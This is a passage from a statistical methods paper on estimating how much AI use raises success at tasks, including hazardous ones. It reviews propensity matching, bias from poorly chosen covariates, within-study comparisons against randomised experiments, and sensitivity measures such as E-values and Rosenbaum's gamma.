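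A propensity model can predict AI use well and still omit an important confounder, though some analysts find good prediction reassuring. They measure it with the c-statistic, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen user a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user. Austin cites two earlier studies in which the c-statistic could not be used to tell whether an important confounder was missing. This is unsurprising, because it measures how well the recorded covariates predict AI use and does not take success into account.

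Fogarty (2019), in *Testing weak nulls in matched observational studies*, calls the assumption that matching leaves no hidden bias "both untestable and untenable". The assumption is untestable with records like these. "Untenable" is a judgement about typical studies, and how far it applies here depends on how people came to use AI and how much the records contain. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta recommend a sensitivity analysis to judge the influence of unrecorded differences.

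### Matching on things that AI changes

When motivation is not recorded, matching users and non-users on hours spent on the exercise instead can remove part of AI's effect or add a new bias. Motivated people work longer, but AI can also change how long people work.

Suppose that half of the users and half of the non-users are highly motivated, so motivation does not bias a simple comparison. Without AI, only highly motivated people work on the exercise for ten hours, and nobody succeeds in less time. AI gets everyone to work for ten hours but helps in no other way. Among people who put in the ten hours, the highly motivated succeed 30% of the time and the others 10%. Users succeed 20% of the time and non-users 15%, so AI adds 5 percentage points.

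An analyst who matches on hours compares each user with a non-user who also worked for ten hours. Those non-users are all highly motivated and succeed 30% of the time, so AI now seems to lower success by 10 points. Matching removes the benefit of persistence and also compares users of mixed motivation with unusually motivated non-users.

The error can also go the other way and overstate how much AI helps. If AI lets a person finish in two hours, matching on hours worked pairs that person with a non-user who worked for only two hours, perhaps because they gave up.

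The number of prompts sent is even less suitable, because sending prompts is how people use AI. Non-users have no prompts to match on, and comparing people who sent many prompts with people who sent few only compares users with other users. Hours spent on the site in the month before AI became available would be a much safer measure of motivation.

People may start using AI during a project because they are stuck, so their progress so far affects both their later AI use and whether they succeed. An analyst can account for this by using each person's progress up to a given date to predict whether they will use AI after it, and using those predictions to weight people at each step.

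Murray and Hernán used this approach to reanalyse the placebo group. At each visit, four months apart, they used a man's medical records up to that point and 39 traits measured at the start to predict whether he would keep taking his pills. In their first reanalysis, published in 2016, the survival gap fell from 10.9 points to 2.5, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Their 2018 models gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points, but most of the intervals included the original 10.9, so the 2016 result is the stronger evidence that the adjustment worked.

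This is encouraging for studies of uplift, but few will have such detailed records. The trial's staff regularly examined every man, whether or not he took his pills, while an AI company's logs cover only its own users.

### Matching on causes of AI use alone

Matching on a covariate can increase the bias, even when the covariate was recorded before AI use began. The clearest case is an instrumental variable, which affects whether people use AI and has no other connection with success. One example is the prize draw for a free AI subscription discussed earlier. Matching on it would remove variation in AI use that has nothing to do with ability.

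Suppose that half of the people on a site win such a draw, that half are highly motivated, and that AI has no effect. Highly motivated people succeed 30% of the time and others 10%.

| Chance of using AI (invented figures) | Low motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Did not win a subscription | 5% | 15% |
| Won a subscription | 85% | 95% |

The draw accounts for most of the variation in AI use. Overall, 55% of users and 45% of non-users are highly motivated, which creates a bias of 2 points if the analyst ignores the draw. An analyst who matches on the draw compares winners only with winners and non-winners only with non-winners. Nearly all winners use AI, and three-quarters of the few winners who do not use it have low motivation. Among non-winners, three-quarters of the few users are highly motivated. Matching therefore increases the gap in motivation between users and non-users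 from 10 percentage points to about 28 within each group, and the bias from 2 points to 5.6.

Economists already knew that this happens in linear models. Ding and colleagues proved that it also happens in a much wider class of models, which includes the example above. They then studied the simplest case, in which the treatment, the outcome, the hidden trait and the instrumental variable are all yes-or-no. They drew the ten probabilities that define this case at random a million times, and adjusting for the instrumental variable made the estimate worse in about 68% of draws. The share in real studies could differ, because real probabilities are not spread evenly between 0 and 1.

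They also discuss an example from Bhattacharya and Vogt on how small classes affect third-graders' reading scores. An instrumental-variable analysis, which uses the random variation instead of removing it by matching, estimated the effect at 8.73 points. An ordinary propensity score analysis gave 6.00, and adding the instrumental variable to the propensity score reduced the estimate to 2.97. This pattern fits the theory if 8.73 is close to the true effect, but the standard errors are 1.3 to 2.0 points, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

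Judea Pearl's *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) recommends leaving out covariates that strongly affect the treatment but barely affect the outcome, and keeping those that strongly affect the outcome. This is harder to apply when a covariate affects both. For example, a subscription may indicate a lot about a person's motivation if they bought it, but nothing if they won it. Matching on paid subscriptions could reduce the bias by making motivation more similar, or increase it by removing other variation in AI use. Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without a doubtful covariate. If the results are close, this particular problem matters little, but if they differ, the analyst needs more information to choose between them.

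Adjusting for a covariate can even create bias. Suppose that people join an online forum either because they like AI or because they are skilled, and that these two traits are unrelated. Liking AI makes people use it but does not affect their success, and forum membership affects neither AI use nor success. A simple comparison of users and non-users is then unbiased. But among forum members, those who don't like AI are especially likely to be skilled, since skill is the other reason to join. Matching on membership would therefore compare users with unusually skilled non-users.

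### Past performance as a stand-in

Matching users with non-users who had similar past success can reduce the bias, because past success partly reflects skill and motivation. Differences in skill and motivation that past success doesn't reflect can still bias the estimate.

In the practice site example, motivation adds 6.4 points of bias. Suppose that before AI became available, the site offered an optional exercise, which 80% of highly motivated people finished but only 20% of the others did. Matching on this record as well as on experience reduces the bias only to 4.7 points, although the record looks informative. A user who finished the exercise has an 86% chance of being highly motivated, but a non-user who finished it has only a 50% chance, because highly motivated people are much rarer among non-users.

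Using several records reduces the bias much more than using one. With five optional exercises, each as informative as the first, the bias falls to about 1.5 points and the estimate to 9.7, reasonably close to the true 8.2. This assumes that each exercise provides new evidence. If the same people missed all five because they were on holiday, the five records would be little more informative than one.

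Past performance is a good guide only to lasting traits. It would not show that someone became determined to solve the exercise last week, after a bet or a job offer. In misuse, such a recent change may be the most important factor. Someone who has just decided to cause harm may have the same record as someone who is merely curious, but may work much harder and be more likely to use AI.

### What happened when researchers added the missing traits

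Researchers can sometimes measure traits that usually go unrecorded and check whether including them changes the estimate. Caliendo, Mahlstedt and Mitnik (2017), in *Unobservable, but Unimportant*, did this for people who became unemployed in Germany between June 2007 and May 2008. They estimated the effects of short training courses, long training courses, and subsidies that cover part of a worker's wage. The sample contained 3,128 people who received one of these within a year and 4,934 who received none.

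The standard records included education, family, region and up to ten years of employment history. Interviews added personality, fathers' backgrounds, friends, access to a car, life satisfaction, and how likely people thought they were to join a programme. Caliendo and colleagues matched people on the standard records, then on the standard records plus the interview answers. They also tried matching on the interview answers without the employment history.

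| Effect on the employment rate after 30 months, in percentage points | No matching | Standard records | Standard records plus interviews | Interviews without employment history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Long training | +0.6 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Wage subsidy | +12.8 | +9.5 | +8.7 | +10.0 |

Adding the interview answers to the standard records changed each estimate by less than one point. Only the change for wage subsidies was close to statistically significant. The effects on earnings also changed little.

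The estimates stayed stable although the added traits were badly unbalanced. Of the people who later took long training, 55% had thought they were very likely to join a programme, compared with 31% of those who received no help. Matching on the standard records reduced the average standardised difference in expectations only from 0.47 to 0.45. For short training, the differences in personality and life satisfaction grew slightly after matching. Anyone who could see only the standard records would have found good balance and missed these differences.

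The bias formula shows why such a large imbalance can cause so little bias. Expecting to join a programme strongly predicts joining one, but it may not predict finding a job once education and employment history are known. Caliendo and colleagues argue that employment histories capture most of the effect of personality and similar traits on later employment, since these stable traits have already shaped a person's past jobs.

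Their last comparison makes this explanation less certain. Using the interviews instead of the employment history also gave similar estimates for short training and wage subsidies, even though it left employment histories unbalanced. There may have been little bias for either set of traits to remove. If so, the study shows that these traits did not matter much in this setting, but it is weaker evidence that a good history can replace them.

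Stable estimates may also be wrong. Caliendo and colleagues point to a study of wage subsidies by Schünemann, Lechner and Wunsch, which compared people on either side of an eligibility cut-off and found no significant effect on finding work. Matching gave a gain of 8.7 points even with all the added traits. The two studies cover different groups of people, so both could be right, but the matching leaves out an obvious confounder. A person receives a wage subsidy only if an employer is willing to hire them, and personality questionnaires don't measure that willingness.

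The reassurance is strongest for uplift studies whose records resemble the German ones. A practice site with years of results on similar exercises has a history of the outcome being predicted. An AI company usually has no such history, even for its own users. For serious misuse, there may be none to collect, because most people who attempt it have never tried anything similar.

How much a bias matters also depends on how common the outcome is. A change of 0.8 percentage points is minor when 68% of subsidised workers have a job after 30 months. If only 1% of people would succeed at a hazardous task without AI, a bias of the same size would make a model that gives no help appear to raise the success rate to 1.8%, an 80% increase.

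Caliendo and colleagues warn against generalising to other programmes, populations and hidden traits, but researchers could repeat their test with AI. They could ask a sample of students or contest entrants about their motivation and confidence before the task begins, then match users to non-users twice, once with the answers and once without. If the estimate changed a lot, the ordinary records would be inadequate. If it did not, researchers could be reassured only about the traits they had asked about.

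## How accurate are adjusted comparisons when the true effect is known?

Researchers can test matching and weighting on a question that a randomised experiment has already answered. In this test, called a within-study comparison, they keep the people who received the treatment but replace the randomised control group with people who went without it for reasons other than random assignment, such as their own choice. They then adjust for the recorded covariates and measure how far the new estimate is from the experimental one.

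The treated people are usually the same in both estimates, so their results cancel out, as Weidmann and Miratrix (2019) explain in *Lurking inferential monsters?*:

bias = (treated − comparison) − (treated − control) = control − comparison,

where each word stands for a group's average outcome. If 30% of the control group and 25% of the matched comparison group succeed, the adjusted estimate is 5 points too high, however well the treated group did. The control group thus lets researchers measure the hidden bias, apart from chance variation.

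### Job training

The method began with Robert LaLonde's 1986 paper on the National Supported Work programme, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to a year of training in the 1970s. The paper replaced the programme's randomised control group with people from two national surveys. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the results and the debate that followed. In the experiment, training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. With the survey groups, adjusting for every recorded trait gave estimated losses of $805 and $1,228. The trainees and the survey groups had little in common to begin with. In 1975, the trainees earned about $3,000, while the men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

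In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much more accurate estimates from the same source. They kept only men with a record of their 1974 earnings and used propensity scores to discard survey members who were unlike the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental benchmark, $1,794 for this smaller sample. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied that the results depended heavily on the choice of sample, and that matching still missed the benchmark in LaLonde's original sample.

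Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with ten methods, most of them modern. After they trimmed the samples to people with comparable counterparts, the methods largely agreed but were not always right. With one survey, the estimates centred on the benchmark of $1,911. With the other, every estimate was negative when the benchmark was $306, though they were too imprecise to rule out that figure.

They also ran a placebo test, which estimates a treatment's effect on something it cannot have changed. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began, and every method estimated a large negative effect. This may be because the test has to leave out an essential covariate, 1975 earnings, or because the records lack something like perseverance. Either way, an analyst without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust the estimates that happened to be right.

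Researchers still test new methods on the data from these 185 trainees and roughly 16,000 survey members, as *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026) does. Success on this data is now weak evidence that a method works, because the designers already know the correct answer.

### Opting out on Twitter

Software settings resemble AI use more closely than job training does, because people decide whether to use something already available to them. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) studied four Twitter features, with millions of users in each case. Three used algorithms to personalise push notifications, email notifications and the main timeline. The fourth filtered out low-quality notifications.

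In each experiment, the control group never had the feature. The treatment group had it by default, and between 1% and 10% switched it off. Comparing the two randomised groups, and allowing for the people who switched it off, gives the true effect on those who kept it. Milli and colleagues made the observational estimates by ignoring the control group and comparing people who kept the feature with people who switched it off, since an analyst without an experiment could make only that comparison.

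In the experiments, all three kinds of personalisation increased the time people spent on Twitter. The observational comparisons suggested a decrease, even after exact matching, regression or propensity score weighting. For the filter, the outcome was how often people blocked strangers who mentioned them. The estimates correctly showed a reduction but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Balance checks did not reveal these errors, since weighting brought the standardised difference below 0.1 for almost all of the 12 covariates.

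One explanation is that "power users", who spend a lot of time on Twitter and know its settings well, are more likely to switch features off. Suppose they spend 60 minutes a day on the site with or without personalisation, while everyone else spends 20 minutes without it and 22 with it. Personalisation adds 2 minutes for the people who keep it, but they still spend 38 minutes less than the people who opt out. Some people may also opt out because they enjoy Twitter more without personalisation, and so spend more time there.

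The covariates included account age, numbers of tweets and followers, and privacy settings, but not how long people had spent on Twitter before the experiment. Time spent was the outcome in three of the four cases, so better records might have helped. But Milli and colleagues point out that people who never change the default setting have no moment of choice, so there is no equivalent to the activity just before it. The same difficulty will arise wherever AI is switched on by default in ordinary software.

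They also see a "Catch-22". Platforms offer choices because nobody can model what each person wants, but adjusting for those choices seems to require such a model. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because an analyst only has to record the traits that affect both the choice and the outcome. It is a fair warning when nearly everyone makes the same choice, as on Twitter, where few users opted out, and on the programming course described earlier, where only 50 students did without AI.

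### Opting in at Microsoft

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) reports a more mixed result from richer data. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of one sample of computers. In a second, similar sample, users had already turned the feature on themselves on 4.5% of devices. Young and Dillon, who work at Microsoft, do not name the feature or the outcomes, so that they can publish the data. One outcome was a general measure of performance, and the other was a yes-or-no result that Microsoft had designed the feature to change.

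People who opted in used their computers more often and more intensively than others. For the general outcome, adjusting for usage patterns and device specifications removed the bias, and all five methods gave 95% intervals that included the experimental result. For the targeted outcome, with the same people, covariates and methods, the experiment showed a 43% fall, but the best observational estimate was a 54% fall, almost the same as the unadjusted estimate.

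Even the successful estimates depended partly on trimming the sample. Young and Dillon dropped devices whose estimated chance of having the feature was below 2.6% or above 97.4%, which removed 33% of the devices without the feature and 8% of those with it. Without trimming, the estimates for the general outcome were somewhat too high, and only the doubly robust method's interval still included the benchmark.

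Tuning, which means choosing a machine-learning model's settings, such as how many times a decision tree may split the data, mattered even more. With poor settings, a model fits the quirks of its training data and predicts new cases badly. Young and Dillon chose settings by testing predictions on data they had held back, and averaged the results of 50 runs. The models that predicted worst gave causal estimates no better than the raw difference between the groups, although they used the same covariates as the others. Analysts can check tuning without an experiment, because they know who opted in and what happened to each device, but tuning can only help them make full use of the covariates they have.

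Young and Dillon suspect that those covariates lacked something that affects both opting in and the targeted outcome. They used a standard set that Microsoft's product group uses in many analyses, which may suit general performance better than a specialised outcome. Among devices with the feature, their best model barely predicted the targeted outcome. Given one device with the outcome and one without, it would rate the first as more likely to have it only 54% of the time. This suggests that a covariate was missing but doesn't prove it, since an outcome that depends mostly on chance is also hard to predict.

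Their figures are also consistent with the feature having a larger effect on the devices of people who chose it. Nearly 99% of devices without the feature had the targeted outcome. If the whole 11-point error came from how the opted-in devices would have done without the feature, only about 88% of them would have had the outcome, compared with 99% of similar devices. A larger effect on the opted-in devices is at least as plausible. Some of them may have had the feature for months, while the experiment lasted two weeks, and the experiment found larger effects on heavily used devices. The 54% could then be close to the true effect on people who opted in, and wrong only as a forecast for everyone. The data cannot show which explanation is right because the experiment excluded people who had already opted in. The same doubt would apply to records of AI use if the keenest users also gain the most.

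The observational data were more accurate for ranking groups than for measuring effects. Across the groups that Young and Dillon compared, the targeted outcome fell by about 23 to 46 points in the experiment and by about 41 to 56 points in the observational sample, but the groups ranked in the same order in both.

### Why the wrong estimate passed a sensitivity check

Young and Dillon also ran a common sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The analysis made the biased estimate, for the targeted outcome, look more robust than the accurate one, for the general outcome. For the targeted outcome, a confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both opting in and the outcome. For the general outcome, 1.3% would be enough, and a hidden trait about as influential as total device use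 could plausibly reach that.

This is because the two effects differed so much in size. The feature changed the general outcome by a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most, so a slight bias could have produced the whole effect. Its effect on the targeted outcome was so large that an error of 11 points still left the estimate far from zero. The check correctly showed that the feature reduces the targeted outcome, but its estimate of the size of the reduction was unreliable.

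Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against other values as well as zero, such as the cost of the treatment. A developer who has promised to act when uplift passes some threshold would naturally test against that threshold. Even that test might not have exposed the error at Microsoft. A hidden trait as influential as device use was for the general outcome would have moved the targeted estimate by only about one point, so an analyst using that trait as a guide would not have suspected an 11-point error.

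### More covariates, or more relevant ones?

Having thousands of covariates does not guarantee a good estimate. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 advertising experiments at Facebook with more than 5,000 recorded features of users. Among people eligible to see an ad, they compared those who saw it with those who did not. For early steps towards a purchase, such as viewing a web page, the experiments showed a median increase of 29%. Adjusting the comparison with a doubly robust machine-learning method gave a median of 83%, and propensity score matching gave 173%. As ratios, which some researchers use for uplift, the experimental median was 1.29 and the adjusted estimates were 1.83 and 2.73. Across all outcomes, the machine-learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about three-quarters of cases.

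Facebook's systems largely determined who saw each ad, using details of individual auctions that the company did not store for later analysis. Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Their estimates were more accurate when few people would have acted without the ad and when many eligible people had not seen it.

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) also used Facebook data, and its estimates came much closer to the true effect. It studied whether seeing a friend share a web link makes people share it too. In the experiment, Facebook hid some friends' posts at random. People who saw the post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook hid it, a ratio of 6.8. For the observational estimates, Eckles and Bakshy replaced the people whose friends' posts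 were hidden with people who had not happened to see a friend's post.

| Covariates in the adjustment | Estimated ratio (true value 6.8) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All of these | 7.4 |

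Adjusting for a single record of closely related past behaviour reduced bias more than adjusting for thousands of less relevant ones, but only where people had such a history. Every adjusted estimate remained badly biased for the fifth of websites that had been least popular before the study. Eckles and Bakshy therefore urge caution about studies of new or rare behaviour, which describes most attempts at hazardous tasks.

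Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the effect was measured as a difference or a ratio. Even with no adjustment, the estimated difference was 0.126 percentage points, not far from the true 0.111, while the estimated ratio was four times too high. When people rarely act without the treatment, the rate to subtract is small, so an error in it distorts the ratio much more than the difference. For a hazardous task, the users' success rate is an upper limit on how many percentage points AI can have added, whatever the hidden differences between users and non-users. This is reassuring if the limit is low enough. Otherwise, we cannot tell from the limit alone whether the model accounts for nearly every success or none.

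### School programmes

The evidence most favourable to adjustment comes from studies of schools. Weidmann and Miratrix used 14 experiments in English primary schools, on programmes such as chess lessons, breakfasts and online maths tutoring. They matched each control school with a school that had not taken part in these trials, using earlier test results, pupils' backgrounds, staffing, budgets and neighbourhood features. With three subjects per programme, this gave 42 estimates of bias. After allowing for chance, the average size of the bias was 0.03 standard deviations of the test score, and no estimate exceeded 0.11. Without matching, the average bias was −0.15, so a programme with no effect would typically have appeared to lower scores.

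The records were unusually good for this purpose because almost all pupils in England sit the same national tests, so both groups had the same outcome measure and a similar earlier test. Weidmann and Miratrix contrast this with a study of small classes in Tennessee, which had no earlier test scores and an average bias of 0.17. They also found that covariate imbalance remaining after matching did not predict which estimates were most biased, which also suggests that balance checks are a poor guide to hidden bias.

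The decision to take part also differed from a decision to use AI, because schools signed up rather than individual pupils, and most of the programmes lasted less than a year and took up little teaching time. A bias of 0.1 can also matter. The experiments could typically detect only effects of about 0.2 or more, so a bias half that size could hide a modest benefit or make one appear where there is none.

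### Letting some people choose and assigning others

Within-study comparisons can mislead if the two groups differ in more than how people got the treatment, for example because researchers measured their outcomes differently. One design avoids this by randomly splitting volunteers into two halves, then using a random draw to decide who gets the treatment in one half and letting people choose in the other. Both halves come from the same population and take the same tests, so any gap between their estimates comes from self-selection or chance.

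Eckles and Bakshy discuss two experiments of this kind, in which students did either mathematics or vocabulary exercises. William Shadish and colleagues ran one with 445 students in 2008, and Steffi Pohl and colleagues repeated it with 202 in 2009. Both teams concluded that adjustment can reproduce the randomised result. Eckles and Bakshy object that the unadjusted estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the randomised ones, so neither experiment shows a clear bias for adjustment to remove. The choice was also unusually simple, because every student knew about both options and was free to choose either.

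Pohl and colleagues held that accuracy depended entirely on the covariates and not on the method of analysis. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the method doesn't matter. It uses data from a randomised experiment on mathematics training, from which earlier researchers had removed everyone whose assignment did not match their preference, so that the remaining people looked as if they had chosen their group. The randomised estimate of the training's effect was 0.76. Propensity score weighting gave a very different estimate, while a model that estimated the measured traits and the effect of training together recovered the randomised one. Test scores measure ability imperfectly, so adjusting for them can leave some bias. The same is true of past results on the practice site.

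Researchers could use the choose-or-be-assigned design on a proxy task to test how well their covariates account for differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. They would need many volunteers. Suppose 500 people choose whether to use AI and another 500 are assigned, half of each group works with AI, and the success rates are about 30% with AI and 20% without. The margin of error on the estimated bias would be about 11 percentage points, larger than the 10-point uplift.

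### Do data on hazardous tasks meet the conditions for success?

Weidmann and Miratrix cite a 2008 review by Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong, which found that adjusted comparisons did best when the treated and untreated groups overlapped well and the covariates strongly predicted both who received the treatment and how they did. Most of the later evidence fits this finding. Adjustment worked well when it used earlier test scores in schools and past sharing on Facebook, but it failed on Twitter without a record of users' earlier time on the site. Microsoft's general outcome is a partial exception, since Young and Dillon recovered the benchmark from patterns of use without an earlier measure of the outcome. Large samples did not prevent errors in the studies of Twitter and of Facebook's ads, which had millions of users.

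A practice site for legal hacking could meet most of the conditions. It has years of results on similar exercises, it scores everyone the same way, and its users and non-users of AI belong to the same community. It could also run a placebo test by matching members on their older results and checking whether those who later took up AI were already doing better than their matches just before they started using it. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery players, with six years of data on earlier earnings, that passed such a test convincingly. The site's weak point is the overlap between users and non-users, which will shrink as fewer members work without AI.

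Novices attempting laboratory work are a harder case because they have no earlier attempts to record. Adjusting for their grades and general experience may work no better than adjusting for general traits did in Eckles and Bakshy's study, which gave an estimate of 20 when the true value was 6.8. The conditions are mostly not met for real misuse, because the behaviour is rare, a person's intent may be recent, and an AI company's logs don't cover non-users and usually don't record outcomes.

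A company could still test its own covariates before relying on them. It could copy Microsoft's design with a harmless AI feature, switching it on at random for some customers, letting others choose whether to use it, and measuring success on an ordinary task in both groups. If the adjusted estimate from the customers who chose closely matched the randomized result, that would support using the same covariates for similar people and outcomes. It would not justify using them for a hazardous task, because Microsoft's covariates worked for one outcome and failed for another on the same computers.

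## How strong would hidden differences have to be to change the answer?

Sensitivity analysis means calculating how strong a hidden trait would have to be to change a conclusion. It dates back to the 1950s dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. Nobody had run an experiment on people, so sceptics could argue that some unmeasured characteristic caused lung cancer and was also more common among smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, calls this characteristic "X" and considers this argument the hardest objection that defenders of the smoking hypothesis faced.

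In 1959, *Smoking and lung cancer*, by Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, calculated how strong a hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers would have to be to explain smokers' higher risk of lung cancer. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden characteristic, X, is the only cause of lung cancer. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then the share of smokers with X divided by the share of non-smokers with X. Any other cause would add cases to both groups and bring the ratio closer to 1. To produce a ratio of nine, X must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers, so at most 11% of non-smokers can have it. For a ratio of 60, the limit is below 2%. Nobody could name such a characteristic, and Cornfield and his colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one.

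They also relied on evidence beyond this calculation. For example, another critic had suggested that the studies began with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have narrowed over time, but Zwahlen notes that it grew.

On the hacking practice site, AI users succeed 2.46 times as often as non-users with the same experience. Under Cornfield's condition, a hidden trait could explain this whole gap only if it were at least 2.46 times as common among users. High motivation is three times as common among users (60%, compared with 20% of matched non-users), so the condition doesn't rule it out as the whole explanation.

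### The E-value

To explain a gap in success, a trait must also affect success. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that takes account of both links. Let R₁ be how many times as common the trait is among users as among similar non-users. Let R₂ be how many times as likely people are to succeed with the trait as without it. The trait can inflate the ratio of success rates by at most

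B = R₁ × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

If the trait has several levels, or there are several traits, R₁ and R₂ are the largest ratios between any two levels or combinations of traits.

For beginners on the practice site, high motivation is 3 times as common among users and makes success 6 times as likely, so B = 18 / 8 = 2.25. Beginners who use AI succeed 3 times as often as matched non-users, so the true ratio can't be lower than 3 / 2.25 = 1.33. The true ratio is 1.5, which is above this limit because B describes the worst case.

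VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced this to a single number, the E-value. It is the strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, to explain away an observed ratio RR completely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the practice site, this is 2.46 + √(2.46 × 1.46), or about 4.4. If one link is weaker than 4.4, the other must be stronger. Since high motivation is 3 times as common among users, it would have to make success about 9 times as likely to explain the whole ratio of 2.46.

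VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. On the practice site, the interval runs from about 2.2 to 2.8, so the E-value for the lower end is 3.8.

A finding with a small P-value can still have a small E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. The link between breastfeeding and a lower risk of childhood leukaemia had a P-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The link with a lower risk of ovarian cancer had a larger P-value, 0.006, and a larger E-value, 3.4. A large enough sample can make a P-value as small as one likes, but the E-value of an estimate depends only on how large the estimated effect is.

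### Safe against zero, but still too large

An E-value of 4.4 suggests that AI probably has some effect, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect is. Ding and VanderWeele also give the strength that both links need to reduce the observed ratio to some other true value, T:

(RR + √(RR × (RR − T))) / T.

A hidden trait could account for the gap between the estimated ratio of 2.46 and the true ratio of 1.5 if it were only about 2.7 times as common among users and made success about 2.7 times as likely. If it is 3 times as common among users, it only needs to make success 2.4 times as likely. Motivation is stronger than that among both beginners and experienced people. An analyst could therefore correctly report that only a strong hidden trait would eliminate the effect, yet estimate a gain of 14.6 points when the true gain is 8.2. Something similar may have happened with Microsoft's targeted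 outcome.

Whether 4.4 is large also depends on the outcome. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, consider an E-value of 2 more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because some known risk factors make suicide 5 or even 10 times as likely. Hidden traits can have effects that large on difficult technical tasks, since a skilled person may be many times as likely as a beginner to succeed.

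Some analysts use a simpler test, which requires the product of the two links to be at least the observed ratio. *The impossible confounder* applies it to the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccines. A trait that fails this test can't explain the result, but one that passes may still be far too weak to explain it. For example, two links of 1.57 have a product of 2.46, but by the formula for B they could create a ratio of at most 1.15.

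### The dispute over E-values

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that the E-value adds no information to the effect estimate. For ratios well above 1, the E-value is roughly twice the ratio, minus 0.5. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it is only a transformation, but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare it to a P-value, which readers can often work out from an estimate and its confidence interval but many still find useful.

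The critics also worry that several hidden traits, each perhaps weak, could act together, so that people who have all of them differ greatly from people who have none. VanderWeele and colleagues respond that the formula covers combinations of traits. They concede that even a large E-value offers little reassurance in such cases, and advise researchers who know of several strong unrecorded confounders to find better data. For many records of AI use, this advice would mean giving up on the estimate, since the records may lack skill, motivation and access to other help.

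Other critics think that E-values make good studies look unreliable. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that E-values can mislead in both directions. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether taking certain painkillers before diagnosis was linked to later psychiatric disorders. Adjusting for 14 traits gave a ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the truth. They then analyzed the data as if nobody had recorded the traits and got a ratio of 1.24, so the bias was only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the two links for the 14 traits together were 9.9 and 261, because each compares the most extreme combinations of traits. With these numbers, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is almost useless.

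An analyst who knew the real strength of these links would therefore have dismissed an estimate that was nearly right. VanderWeele and colleagues had already offered a partial answer in 2019, suggesting that analysts compare the E-value with the links for a rougher version of the hidden traits, such as five levels of motivation. This version often accounts for most of the bias and has much weaker links to AI use and success. The suggestion is sensible, but an analyst then has to judge how strong those links would be for traits that were never recorded.

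Researchers often skip that judgement. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 articles that reported E-values. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) reports that only 34 of these named a specific confounder that the study had not accounted for. Among the articles that judged confounding unlikely to affect their results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, meaning that the interval already included no effect. Articles without E-values were hardly better, since 52 of the 69 in a comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

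### Rosenbaum's gamma

Paul Rosenbaum's method starts from matched pairs of one user and one non-user. Gamma (Γ) is the largest factor by which the odds of using AI may differ between two people with the same recorded covariates. If matching has removed every relevant difference, Γ is 1 and each member of a pair was equally likely to be the one who used AI. In general, one member's chance of being the user may have been as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), which is two-thirds when Γ is 2.

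The practice site has 1,760 highly motivated experienced people, of whom 1,440 use AI and 320 do not, so their odds of using AI are 4.5. Among the other 2,240 experienced people, 960 use AI and 1,280 do not, so their odds are 0.75. The true Γ is 4.5 / 0.75 = 6, and it is also 6 among beginners.

The analyst doesn't know Γ, so they raise it until hidden bias could explain the result. Only pairs in which one person succeeded and the other failed are informative. If the site's analyst forms 3,200 pairs, we would expect about 638 in which only the user succeeded and 206 in which only the non-user did, so the user succeeded in 76% of the informative pairs. If AI made no difference to anyone, this share should not exceed Γ / (1 + Γ), apart from chance. At Γ = 2 the limit is 67%, so hidden bias of that size can't explain the result. At about Γ = 2.7 the limit is 73%, and the excess over it is no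 longer statistically significant.

The true Γ of 6 is well above 2.7, even though AI does help. Γ limits only how strongly a hidden trait affects AI use, so the worst-case calculation allows the trait to predict almost perfectly which member of a pair will succeed. Motivation is a much weaker predictor. A Γ above 2.7 therefore means that the data can't settle whether AI helps.

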